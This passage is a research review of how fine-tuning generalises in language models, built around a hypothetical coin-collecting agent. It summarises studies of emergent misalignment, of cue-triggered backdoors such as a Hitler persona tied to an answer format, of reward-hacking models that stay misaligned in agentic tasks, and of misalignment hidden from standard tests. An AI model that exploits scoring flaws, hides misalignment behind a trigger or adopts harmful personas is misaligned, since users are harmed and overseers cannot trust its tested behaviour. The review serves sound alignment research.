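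They prove a version of this for a linear model with many spare parameters. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, there are at least 100 exceptions, and the shortcut is much less noisy than the intended feature, the model gets at least two-thirds of new cases in the worst group wrong. Under similar conditions but without the spare parameters, a model trained on the reweighted data has an error rate below one-quarter.

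A long-term goal could survive training in the same way if it fits ordinary episodes with fewer special cases than the short-term goal. This is plausible when the model's inputs don't show where the episode ends. Unlike "get coins", "get coins before the cut-off" requires an estimate of the cut-off, which will sometimes be wrong. The long-term goal's advantage disappears if the cut-off is obvious or never affects the best action.

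The result also casts doubt on the simplest remedy, giving conflicts more weight. In the theorem, a sufficiently large model reaches the same solution with or without the extra weight. Discarding common examples does change the solution, because the model has fewer of them to memorise. Training on a balanced 3.4% of the hair images cut a large network's error on the worst group to 15.1%.

Later work makes the finding look less general. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks without the extra weights and found that larger ones did no worse on rare groups. Larger pretrained networks did better on the bird images and on a language task. Vasudeva and colleagues found that, on four benchmarks, training with Adam gave higher accuracy on the worst group than standard gradient descent did. Large pretrained models trained with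 Adam, which include most language models, may therefore be less prone to keeping the shortcut than the 2020 results imply.

Some evidence suggests that networks handle such exceptions with a few neurons. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, removed up to three neurons from a network trained on the bird images. Its training accuracy changed by as much as 12 percentage points on the rare groups, but by only about 2 points on the common ones. This resembles a patch, but the network correctly classified only 48% of the training images in one rare group, so it had not memorised most of them.

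### How far a local change spreads

Research on memorisation explains how a lesson can stay local, while *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves that fine-tuning on a few examples must sometimes change a model's behaviour on other inputs. The paper defines spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some set of those other inputs.

Their theory lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the output for a given input. In the two-parameter illustration, the list is (1, s) for a banker trade and (1, 0) for a conflict without the banker. The lists overlap because b affects both situations. The change in the unmarked conflict is the dot product of the two lists, divided by the squared length of the banker's list and multiplied by the required rise of 4. This gives 4/(1 + s²), which is the earlier formula for b.

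For a general network, Awasthi and colleagues prove that spillover is at least a constant times γ²R²/σ². R is the size of the error that fine-tuning corrects, and σ is the largest effect that a parameter change of fixed size can have on the training outputs. The overlap γ² measures how much a unit parameter change affects the outputs on other inputs. It is the average squared effect in whichever direction makes this smallest, among the directions the training examples can push the parameters. For one kind of conflict in the illustration, γ² = 1/(1 + s²), σ² = 1 + s² and R² = 16, so γ²R²/σ² equals b².

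The guarantee weakens as training examples are added, because it depends on the direction with the least overlap. With two kinds of conflict, training can raise one cue weight and lower the other, which has no effect on an unmarked conflict. The overlap is then zero, so the guaranteed spillover is also zero, even though b actually increases with the number of kinds. The theorem supports the claim that a few conflicts can have effects beyond their own context, but it does not establish the variety formula. It also gives only the size of the change, so by itself it does not show whether the coin agent would become more or less keen on the mine.

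In their experiments, spillover increased with overlap in both a linear model and a small network with one attention layer. Outputs sometimes changed more for inputs further from the training examples. A penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values reduced that movement, but large overlap still produced large spillover. Behavior in a conflict that looks nothing like a banker trade could thus change a lot if the same parameters govern both.

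In real networks, those effects are hard to separate into a general part and a cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that they add up if a model's output is a sum of parts with separate parameters. In the illustration, which has this form, two conflicts share an overlap of 1 through b, plus s² if they also share a cue. But a language model uses many of the same parameters for both the general part and the cue.

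The theorem also applies only when fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the model behaves almost linearly. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regularisation to keep fine-tuning in this range and notes that ordinary fine-tuning does not always stay there.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied language models that behave badly in many situations after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. They compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found moderate to high overlap between the changes on the training prompts and those on unrelated test prompts. This is only an indirect test of the theory, because they measured activity rather than parameter effects.

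### Lower weights and exact limits

A general change might lead the agent to give later coins less weight or no weight at all. An agent that gives them less weight would turn down ten later coins but might still accept a thousand.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse a similar difference. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and the environment keeps copies of agents whose choices it rewards. One kind of agent uses the same weights in every situation. If it gives the task any weight, a valuable enough task will make it break the rule almost every time, even where the environment never rewards that. In their worked example, the best possible fixed weights tracked ordinary trade-offs well, but where the rule should have been absolute, a valuable enough task still made the agent break it more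 often than not.

Another kind of agent keeps a separate count for each situation. If its chance of breaking the rule starts at 50%, then in a situation where breaking the rule never earns reward, that chance falls to 1/(n + 2) after n encounters. This is 33% after one encounter and 8% after ten, however valuable the task is. But in a situation the agent has never met, the chance is still 50%. To do better there, the agent has to pool its experience across situations that it treats as alike.

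When exposure is rare, the coarser approach of using fixed weights can be better. The counting agent overtook the best fixed weights only after about nine encounters per situation. The comparison somewhat favours fixed weights, since the researchers chose them knowing the full environment. But it suggests that an agent would learn exact limits poorly from a few conflicts of each kind, and that a general weight could do more good at first, though a large enough offer could still sway the agent.

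The researchers also trained small neural networks in this environment. One network received an extra input that marked the situations where the rule was absolute, but this cue did not help it learn a firm limit. When the task became twice as valuable as anything in training, this network broke the rule 43% of the time, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical network without the marker. A developer who labels conflicts clearly might therefore get a patch that fails even in the situations it covers when the stakes are high enough.

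Networks that learned only from new examples quickly lost the lesson when later training rewarded only the task. They had met each situation about 139 times, yet after three or four contrary encounters per situation they broke the rule more than 97% of the time. A network that kept training on its whole history broke it only 12% of the time after 21 contrary encounters. These experiments tested rules of conduct, not goal horizons, but if later training rewards long-term concern, the results are a reason to spread conflicts throughout training rather than put them all at the beginning.

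## Evidence that a broad change can be easier to learn than a narrow one

The coin agent's existing abilities partly determine what it learns from its conflicts, because fine-tuning tends to reuse features that pre-training developed well. If one of those features is very general, a narrow set of examples could change behaviour far outside its subject, as experiments on language models have shown.

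Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with incorrect advice on many subjects, and with reinforcement learning as well as supervised training.

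A model trained on insecure code could learn to write insecure code or to be harmful in general. Both lessons fit the training examples, just as two lessons fit the banker's trades. Trained models often learned the general lesson. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this, and tries to explain why it happens.

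### Training a model to give only bad medical advice

The researchers tried to make a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, and found this difficult. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions. It also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and with smaller shares it learned neither the narrow nor the broad behavior well. The misaligned general answers disappeared only when the bad advice was diluted 1:12, and by then the model had hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

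A direct penalty worked much better. The researchers wrote parallel examples of good and bad advice in other subjects, such as finance. During training, they penalised the model for changing the probabilities it gave to this text. The penalty used KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

| Training data | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
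|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice, diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty on changes in other subjects | Up to 65% | 0% |

So the network can represent the narrow lesson, and a model that learns it gives bad medical advice at least as often as a broadly misaligned one. But when the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models turned back into broadly misaligned ones. In the two-parameter illustration, a patch and a general change fit the trades equally well, so an agent that began with a perfect patch would have kept it. The medical models didn't stay narrow, which suggests the broad version fitted their training data better.

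### A lower loss from a smaller change

Soligo and colleagues compared the two versions on efficiency and stability. A version is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the parameters, as measured by the norm of the change. To test this, the researchers multiplied each finished change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The broad version's lowest loss was below the narrow version's, and it usually reached that loss with a smaller change.

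Stability describes how well a solution survives random disturbance. If x stands for the learned parameters and y for noise at right angles to them, the disturbed parameters are

x' = √(1 − ε²)x + εy.

When y is as long as x, this formula changes the direction of x but not its length. At ε = 0.5, x' still has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with x. The researchers increased ε and measured how fast the loss rose. The loss rose more for the narrow version at every noise level.

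These results held for three kinds of fine-tuning. The smallest trained a single steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to one layer's activations, and the other two trained small add-ons of different sizes. Stability probably matters in training because each batch is a random sample, so it pushes the parameters slightly off course. A solution that tolerates these pushes should be easier to find and keep.

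The advantage seems to come from pre-training. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad direction affected the model's predictions on the kind of text it saw in pre-training more than the narrow one did. The broad version also moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow version did, even on medical questions. A network that already has a powerful ability to produce harmful text can fit examples of bad medical advice by strengthening that ability slightly.

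### The cost of a gate that misses

This explains why the broad change can be small, but not why it fits medical examples better than a change designed for medicine. The researchers suggested that a narrow model has to learn a condition, "if the question is medical, give bad advice", and that it applies this condition imperfectly. The broad model gives bad advice on every topic, so it doesn't need to recognize medical questions.

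Rare misses can greatly increase the average loss because supervised training uses cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the training answer a probability of p. Suppose the broad model always gives the bad training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.6 on the 95% of questions where its gate works and 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.83, which is higher than the broad model's, even though it gives the bad answer a higher average probability (0.57 against 0.50). To have a lower loss than the broad model, its gate would have to miss fewer than about 3% of the questions.

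One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A model could also treat doubtful cases as medical, which would spoil some answers about diet or exercise but would not lead it to choose Hitler as a dinner guest. The gate might still be poor early in training, when the two versions are competing, and the broad version might be well established by the time the gate improves. The researchers offered the argument as a possibility and had not tested it.

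A simpler explanation may be enough, namely that a model can change its general character just by making some kinds of answer more likely, while learning a conditional rule requires it to connect a feature of the question to a feature of the answer. The bad advice also came from GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to be subtly harmful, so a short general instruction could reproduce the training data. "Take the sooner coins" is a similarly short instruction for the trades.

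The gate argument is weak in reinforcement learning, where most reward conflicts would occur. Suppose the bad answer in the example earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. Expected reward would then equal the average probability of the bad answer, so the narrow model would earn 0.57 and the broad one 0.50. A coin agent that fails to recognise one banker in twenty loses a few coins on that trade but gets no extra penalty for having been confident. If conflicts produce a general goal change under reinforcement learning, the cause would have to be something else, such as efficiency or stability.

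### Narrow versions, real and apparent

The researchers also produced the narrow version by repeating a very small number of distinct examples many times, with no penalty on other subjects. This matters for anyone who trains on rare conflicts. With the smallest add-on, about four examples produced a narrow model, but five sometimes caused broad misalignment. With a larger add-on, between 15 and 25 examples produced a narrow model. The narrow models made this way also gave bad medical advice much less often than normally trained ones, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

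If a developer repeats a hundred trades to strengthen the training signal, but the trades cover only a few distinct situations, the coin agent might just learn the right response to each situation. The numbers may not apply to other models or lessons.

A model that appears to have learned only a narrow change can also have partly learned the broad one. Some models trained with a weak penalty on other subjects gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but scaling up the change that fine-tuning had made to their parameters made them broadly misaligned. Training had moved them in the broad direction, but not far enough to affect their answers. Scaling up the change did not have this effect on models trained with a stronger penalty.

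Developers could adapt this test to conflict training. Suppose the coin agent refuses every banker but still digs the mine. The developer could magnify the parameter change from the trades and offer the mine again. If the magnified agent stops digging and collects coins, the trades had started to shorten its goal horizon, and more varied training might complete the change. If it still digs, the change is more likely to be a patch. Magnifying any change can damage a network, so the developer would have to check that the agent remained competent.

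Internal measurements can also reveal a small broad change. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a feature the researchers called a "toxic persona" became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. When they mixed correct and harmful advice on a single subject, the model's answers became broadly misaligned once about a quarter of the advice was harmful.

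### How far the broad change reaches

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the damage depends on how closely a new prompt resembles the training data, which challenges the idea that these models become harmful everywhere. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran 822 user prompts through it and measured how far the internal activity for each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts that had been further away drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers compared average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts.

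The format of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, it caused about half as much misalignment on average. The usual test questions resemble requests for advice, so they are closer to the medical data than to the code.

This complicates a main finding of Soligo and colleagues, that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirmed it for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3%. The shared direction may partly represent giving bad advice rather than harm in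 general.

For the coin agent, this suggests something between a patch and a general goal change. Conflict training might affect conflicts that the network represents similarly to a banker's offer, with a weaker effect on less similar ones and little effect on the mine. The result doesn't contradict the efficiency experiments, because Li and colleagues did not compare a broad solution with a narrow one.

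Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. If some schedule had produced a narrower change, one run should have learned the financial data better than another while also behaving better on general questions. With more than 200 test questions, the largest such advantage was only about two to five points on a 100-point scale. This supports the view that gradient descent doesn't easily find the narrow solution without an added penalty, though it covers only one model and one dataset.

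Another of their results suggests that some broad misalignment may come from forgetting. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site, using the highest-voted answers in one dataset and the lowest-voted in another. Both datasets made the models broadly misaligned, though the low-voted answers had a larger effect. Training on good chemistry answers shouldn't amplify a concept of harm in the model, but it may have weakened the earlier safety training and let habits from pre-training return.

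However, forgetting can't explain everything. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their misaligned models, but with good answers instead of bad ones, and the controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. Forum posts may disturb a model's safety training more than good answers in an assistant's usual style do.

Surface features can also mislead researchers about how easily a model reverts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a model on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. If conflict episodes are shorter than ordinary ones, a developer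 could likewise conclude that training had changed a model's goals when the model had instead learned something about length.

The effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average increase ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship to model size. The two newest models had the smallest increases. Qwen's near-zero score may come from its unusual architecture, which the fine-tuning could only partly modify, and some of Ministral's increase may reflect a general loss of ability.

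Insecure code, the original cause of emergent misalignment, had little effect in these tests. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the 2025 study, though discrimination increased. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions built for coding. How broadly a model generalizes therefore depends on the model as well as the examples, and results from a few models in 2025 may not hold for later ones.

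### Rewarding good behaviour in one subject

Nearly all these experiments used supervised training on bad examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour in a similar way. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary training mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture alone.

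The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and other subjects. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

A stricter test used only health conversations in the 5%. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and the average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 points. In coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Its improvement on a general misalignment test based on the 2025 work was small and could have been due to chance.

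The reward caused the change. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. The original rewards had improved seven.

More frequent refusals explain only some of the gains. The new model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when only prompts that both models answered were counted. A model that had become better at recognising tests might also score higher. The new model did better on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use, where this is less likely, though the average gain was only 3.6 points.

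This is the best evidence so far that a small share of reinforcement learning can have effects far outside its subject. But that share was 50 times as large as the coin agent's one conflict in a thousand, and the conversations were deliberately varied and difficult. Even the health-only data covered many different situations. A hundred similar trades with a banker would be much less likely to make the agent generalise.

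The same study also suggests that earlier training can narrow the effect of later training. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of their model on bad medical advice, one that had been trained on good traits with reinforcement learning and one from before that training. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by similar amounts, 0.31 for the first version and 0.35 for the second. On the general misalignment test, the first lost only 0.08 and the second lost 0.36. The first version therefore learned most of the bad medical behaviour with much less of the broad effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the good traits or reinforcement learning in general limited that effect.

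That protection would be a problem if the model already had a beyond-episode goal. Long reinforcement learning might entrench that goal in the same way, so that later conflicts changed little besides the model's response to bankers. This is another reason to start conflict training early, besides the risk that the model becomes situationally aware.

### Whether a shorter goal horizon is a ready-made concept

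Harmful behaviour may spread easily because pre-training text contains so many examples of it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied internal features that grow stronger when four open models learn from bad examples. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and adjusting these features in misaligned models restored nearly normal behaviour. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm.

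Li and colleagues argue against describing the result as a general evil persona. After fine-tuning, models were less harmful on prompts further from the training data, but ordinary models instructed to be evil did not consistently show this pattern. Both findings could be right if models have features for villainy and fine-tuning activates them mainly on prompts that resemble the training examples.

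"Be helpful" seems to be a looser concept. Before their training experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of many OpenAI models on a large set of alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.11, and the largest shared factor explained 28% of the variation. Scores on these tests are partly related, but a model can improve on some without improving on the rest.

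There is some evidence that language models also have a general representation of sooner and later. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a direction in the activity of Qwen3-32B that separates short-term answers from long-term ones. Adding this direction or its opposite as the model ran shifted its choices strongly towards either a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. The effect carried over to these money choices even though the direction came from a different kind of question. Conflict training would therefore have at least one existing representation to adjust.

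But changing how a model answers questions about money may not change what it pursues. Developers also want the coin agent to have an unusual goal. It should work hard and plan carefully for ten minutes, while not caring about anything that happens afterwards. Human writing has many impatient and reckless characters, but they tend to plan badly even over ten minutes. The closest familiar figure might be a conscientious contractor who doesn't care what happens to the building after the job ends. A model may have learned this concept in pre-training, but it probably appears there less often and less vividly than villainy.

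Ordinary assistant training already pushes a model to look far ahead, and training for good traits could also add to that pressure. The traits in the OpenAI study include avoiding unnecessary risk and irreversible harm, and the researchers wanted models to respect long-term concerns. Rewarding these traits might strengthen the tendency to look far ahead, which the training conflicts are meant to weaken.

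Experts predicted emergent misalignment badly, so intuition is a poor guide here. The comparison by Soligo and colleagues could be adapted to test directly whether the broad change is easier to learn. A developer could train one agent on varied trades without restriction, train another on the same trades with a penalty for any change in its choices elsewhere, and then compare their efficiency and stability. The developer would first have to check, using conflicts unlike the trades, that the unrestricted agent had changed its goal. If that agent fitted the trades better with a smaller change, and the penalised agent's patch broadened once the penalty was removed, then a shorter goal horizon would be easier for that model to learn than a patch. If the patch stayed narrow, more training on the same trades would be unlikely to stop the agent from digging the mine.

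## Evidence that trained behaviour stays tied to recognised contexts

The coin agent's trades are scattered among ordinary episodes, and this mixture can affect both how strongly the agent learns a behaviour and in which contexts the behaviour appears. In several experiments, models trained on such mixtures seemed unchanged until something in the prompt resembled the rare examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for emergent misalignment that appears only with such a cue.

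### Poisonous fish recipes

The researchers collected the names of 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish recipe in the training data contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves in a baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked the models eight general questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, each in a plain version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

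After training on the 20% mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. The same questions without the maritime or fishing context produced no misaligned answers. The researchers had discarded any answer that was itself a recipe, so the model had learned to do more than give poisonous fish recipes. Mentioning the sea also led it to behave badly on subjects unrelated to cooking.

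A narrow cue can therefore trigger a context-specific patch that affects many kinds of choices. The coin agent might stop caring about later coins whenever a banker is present, whatever choice it faces, and start caring again when the banker leaves. A developer who offered it the mine with a banker nearby would see it collect coins instead, and could mistake this for a general goal change.

GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less cleanly. It gave some misaligned answers to plain questions even after the 10% mix, and more after the 30% mix. The behaviour it learned was partly general and partly tied to the cue, like most of the solutions in the two-parameter illustration.

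### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The instruction was to answer inside a Python template, which made a general question look a little like a programming task.

When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. Without the prompt, its rate stayed below 0.4% in every mix, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, with a rate of 31.2% under the coding prompt at the 20% mix and at most 2.1% without it in any mix. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time in general and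 65% in a coding context. A small share of ordinary conversation therefore removed nearly all the misalignment that a standard test would detect, but much of the misalignment in coding contexts remained.

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of the cued behaviour under the coding prompt only from 22.3% to 25.0%, so the model had apparently learned most of the behaviour from the smaller share. Some of it remained even with 5% insecure code. Other signs of programming also worked as cues, including a web-programming template and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, so the model was responding to something broader than one specific wording.

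If conflicts work like the insecure code, the coin agent will take the three coins from any banker and still dig the mine. The comparison is closest for assistants whose ordinary training works against what they learn from the conflicts. In the insecure-code training, each ordinary conversation rewarded good answers to the kind of question later used as a test, whereas the coin agent's ordinary episodes are neutral.

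### Good behaviour in chat only

A developer might instead correct a model after it has learned something bad. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without that prompt, while the untrained model gave none.

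The difference is real but small, since 0.41% of 2,400 answers (800 from each of three models) is only about ten. Later training on good examples therefore left far less cued misalignment than mixing did, although the comparison did not control for the amount of data. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of good examples.

Much more misalignment remained in a more realistic case. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the researchers then gave the models safety training on prompts that resembled chat. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of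 actions towards a goal. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

This is more worrying for conflict training than the recipes are, because nobody planted a cue. The safety training covered one broad kind of situation, and its effect mostly did not extend beyond it. Training on conflicts presented as conversations about money could similarly change what a model does in conversations but leave its long-term goals intact when it works on its own for a week. However, 70% is the worst result from several tests, and the safety training did not include the agentic tasks on which it failed, so the result doesn't show what more varied safety training would have done.

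### Why mixing hid some misalignment and not the rest

Mixing had much less effect in the medical-advice experiments, where a model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of its data was bad. The kind of bad data cannot fully explain the difference, because Dubiński and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice mixed with ordinary conversation, and it showed misalignment mainly when the user asked for an explanation suited to a complete beginner. Differences in format between the bad and harmless data cannot fully explain it either, because the poisonous and harmless recipes had the same format.

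The experiments also differed in several other ways, including the models, the ordinary data and the strength of the original effect. Training on insecure code alone made about 20% of GPT-4o's general answers misaligned, compared with about 40% for the medical model, so the ordinary conversations had less misalignment to suppress. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

The rest is conjecture. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by shifting the model's tendencies everywhere and by attaching new tendencies to particular features, and that ordinary data mainly counteracts the general shift. In the illustration, b corresponds to the general shift and the cue weights to the tendencies attached to features. Another possibility is that models recognise a format more reliably than a subject. A Python template is easy to identify, whereas it can be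 unclear whether a question about diet is medical. That would fit the leakage in GPT-4.1 after the fish recipes, though GPT-4o kept the same two subjects separate.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, provide the best evidence that contrast with ordinary data can tie a learned behaviour to a cue. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from such data if it and the model that wrote the data started out identical. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that a normal copy had written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned other names.

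Without ordinary lists for contrast, even twenty times as many of the original lists produced German at most 4% of the time. When the total number of lists was fixed, the effect was strongest with 30% of them coming from the German-speaking copy, and it vanished when all of them did.

The researchers explain this with a regression model similar to the two-parameter illustration. Let b stand for the number-list task and u for the name Michael. Every German-derived list contains both, so training can raise the weight on either. If the name is half as strong a feature as the task (s = 0.5), the task accounts for 3.2 of the required rise of 4 in log-odds and the name for only 0.8. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so the log-odds rise from −2 to −1.2, a 23% chance of German. If training also includes ordinary lists, which contain the task without any German,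 b is forced to zero. The name then accounts for the whole rise of 4, and the chance of German is 88%.

Misalignment also stayed tied to its training context in one experiment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of exploiting a scoring rule, all under one system prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as before this training. When four-fifths of the training data was instead normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the original prompt rose to 15.7%, and the rate under the normal prompt did not change.

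The ordinary examples had the strongest effect when they closely matched the other examples in task and format. Unrelated instructions alone did not produce the effect. This qualifies the poisoning results, in which extra clean data made little difference. A developer who pairs each banker's offer with a near-identical choice where waiting earns the reward could be teaching the agent to check whether a banker is present.

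Contrast does not explain every result, though. The medical-advice mixtures also contained a close contrast, but the misalignment still spread. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 100,000 of the lists without any contrast.

### Ninety answers and a format

A cue can control whether a model adopts a whole persona, even when very few training examples contain that cue. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 questions and answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and no single fact identified him. After fine-tuning on only these answers, GPT-4.1 adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

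The researchers then gave the 90 examples a distinctive answer format and mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary ones. The resulting model behaved like Hitler when a prompt asked for that format and normally otherwise. In later tests by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained this way said they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked to give their name in that format, and 11% of their answers to general questions in the format were misaligned.

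Training on the 90 facts alone produced a broad change, while training on the same facts mixed with ordinary examples produced a change tied to a format. This comparison is closer than the one between code and medicine because the model and the facts stayed the same. But the researchers added the format and the ordinary examples together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Training also went through the data seven times, which gives the 90 examples more influence than their 3% share suggests.

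Betley and colleagues offer an explanation for the broad half of this result, based on a similar experiment in which 208 outdated bird names made GPT-4.1 behave as if it were living in the 19th century. They speculate that being old-fashioned only about birds may be harder for the model to represent, because pre-training text includes many 19th-century speakers but none who are Victorian only about birds. If this is right, ordinary examples overcome the model's existing preference for the general version, and the number needed depends on how familiar that version is. If models have no familiar concept of an agent that cares about nothing after the episode, a few ordinary examples could be enough to keep that lesson tied to bankers.

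A cue doesn't have to appear in the training data to affect behaviour, so a developer who searches the data for cues may not find them all. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on the kindly goals of the Terminator in the later films. When a prompt said the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model sometimes adopted the original Terminator's murderous goals.

### Accidental cues in released models

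Developers also create cues unintentionally. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that this happens because companies assemble training data from separate sets, each written to teach one behaviour and with its own wording and format. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. The model could add, but something about the question had triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

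The researchers built a program that searches for prompts on which a model uses an ordinary behaviour in the wrong place. Among the 75 prompts it selected for each model, unwarranted contradictions appeared on 52% for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The failures occur in models from several companies, but these figures give little indication of how common they are in normal use, since the program looked for the worst prompts it could find. Most kinds of failure became only slightly less frequent when the researchers rephrased the prompts, so they did not depend mainly on exact wording.

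To find the causes, Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code because it had learned to associate such wording with code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single set of programming exercises.

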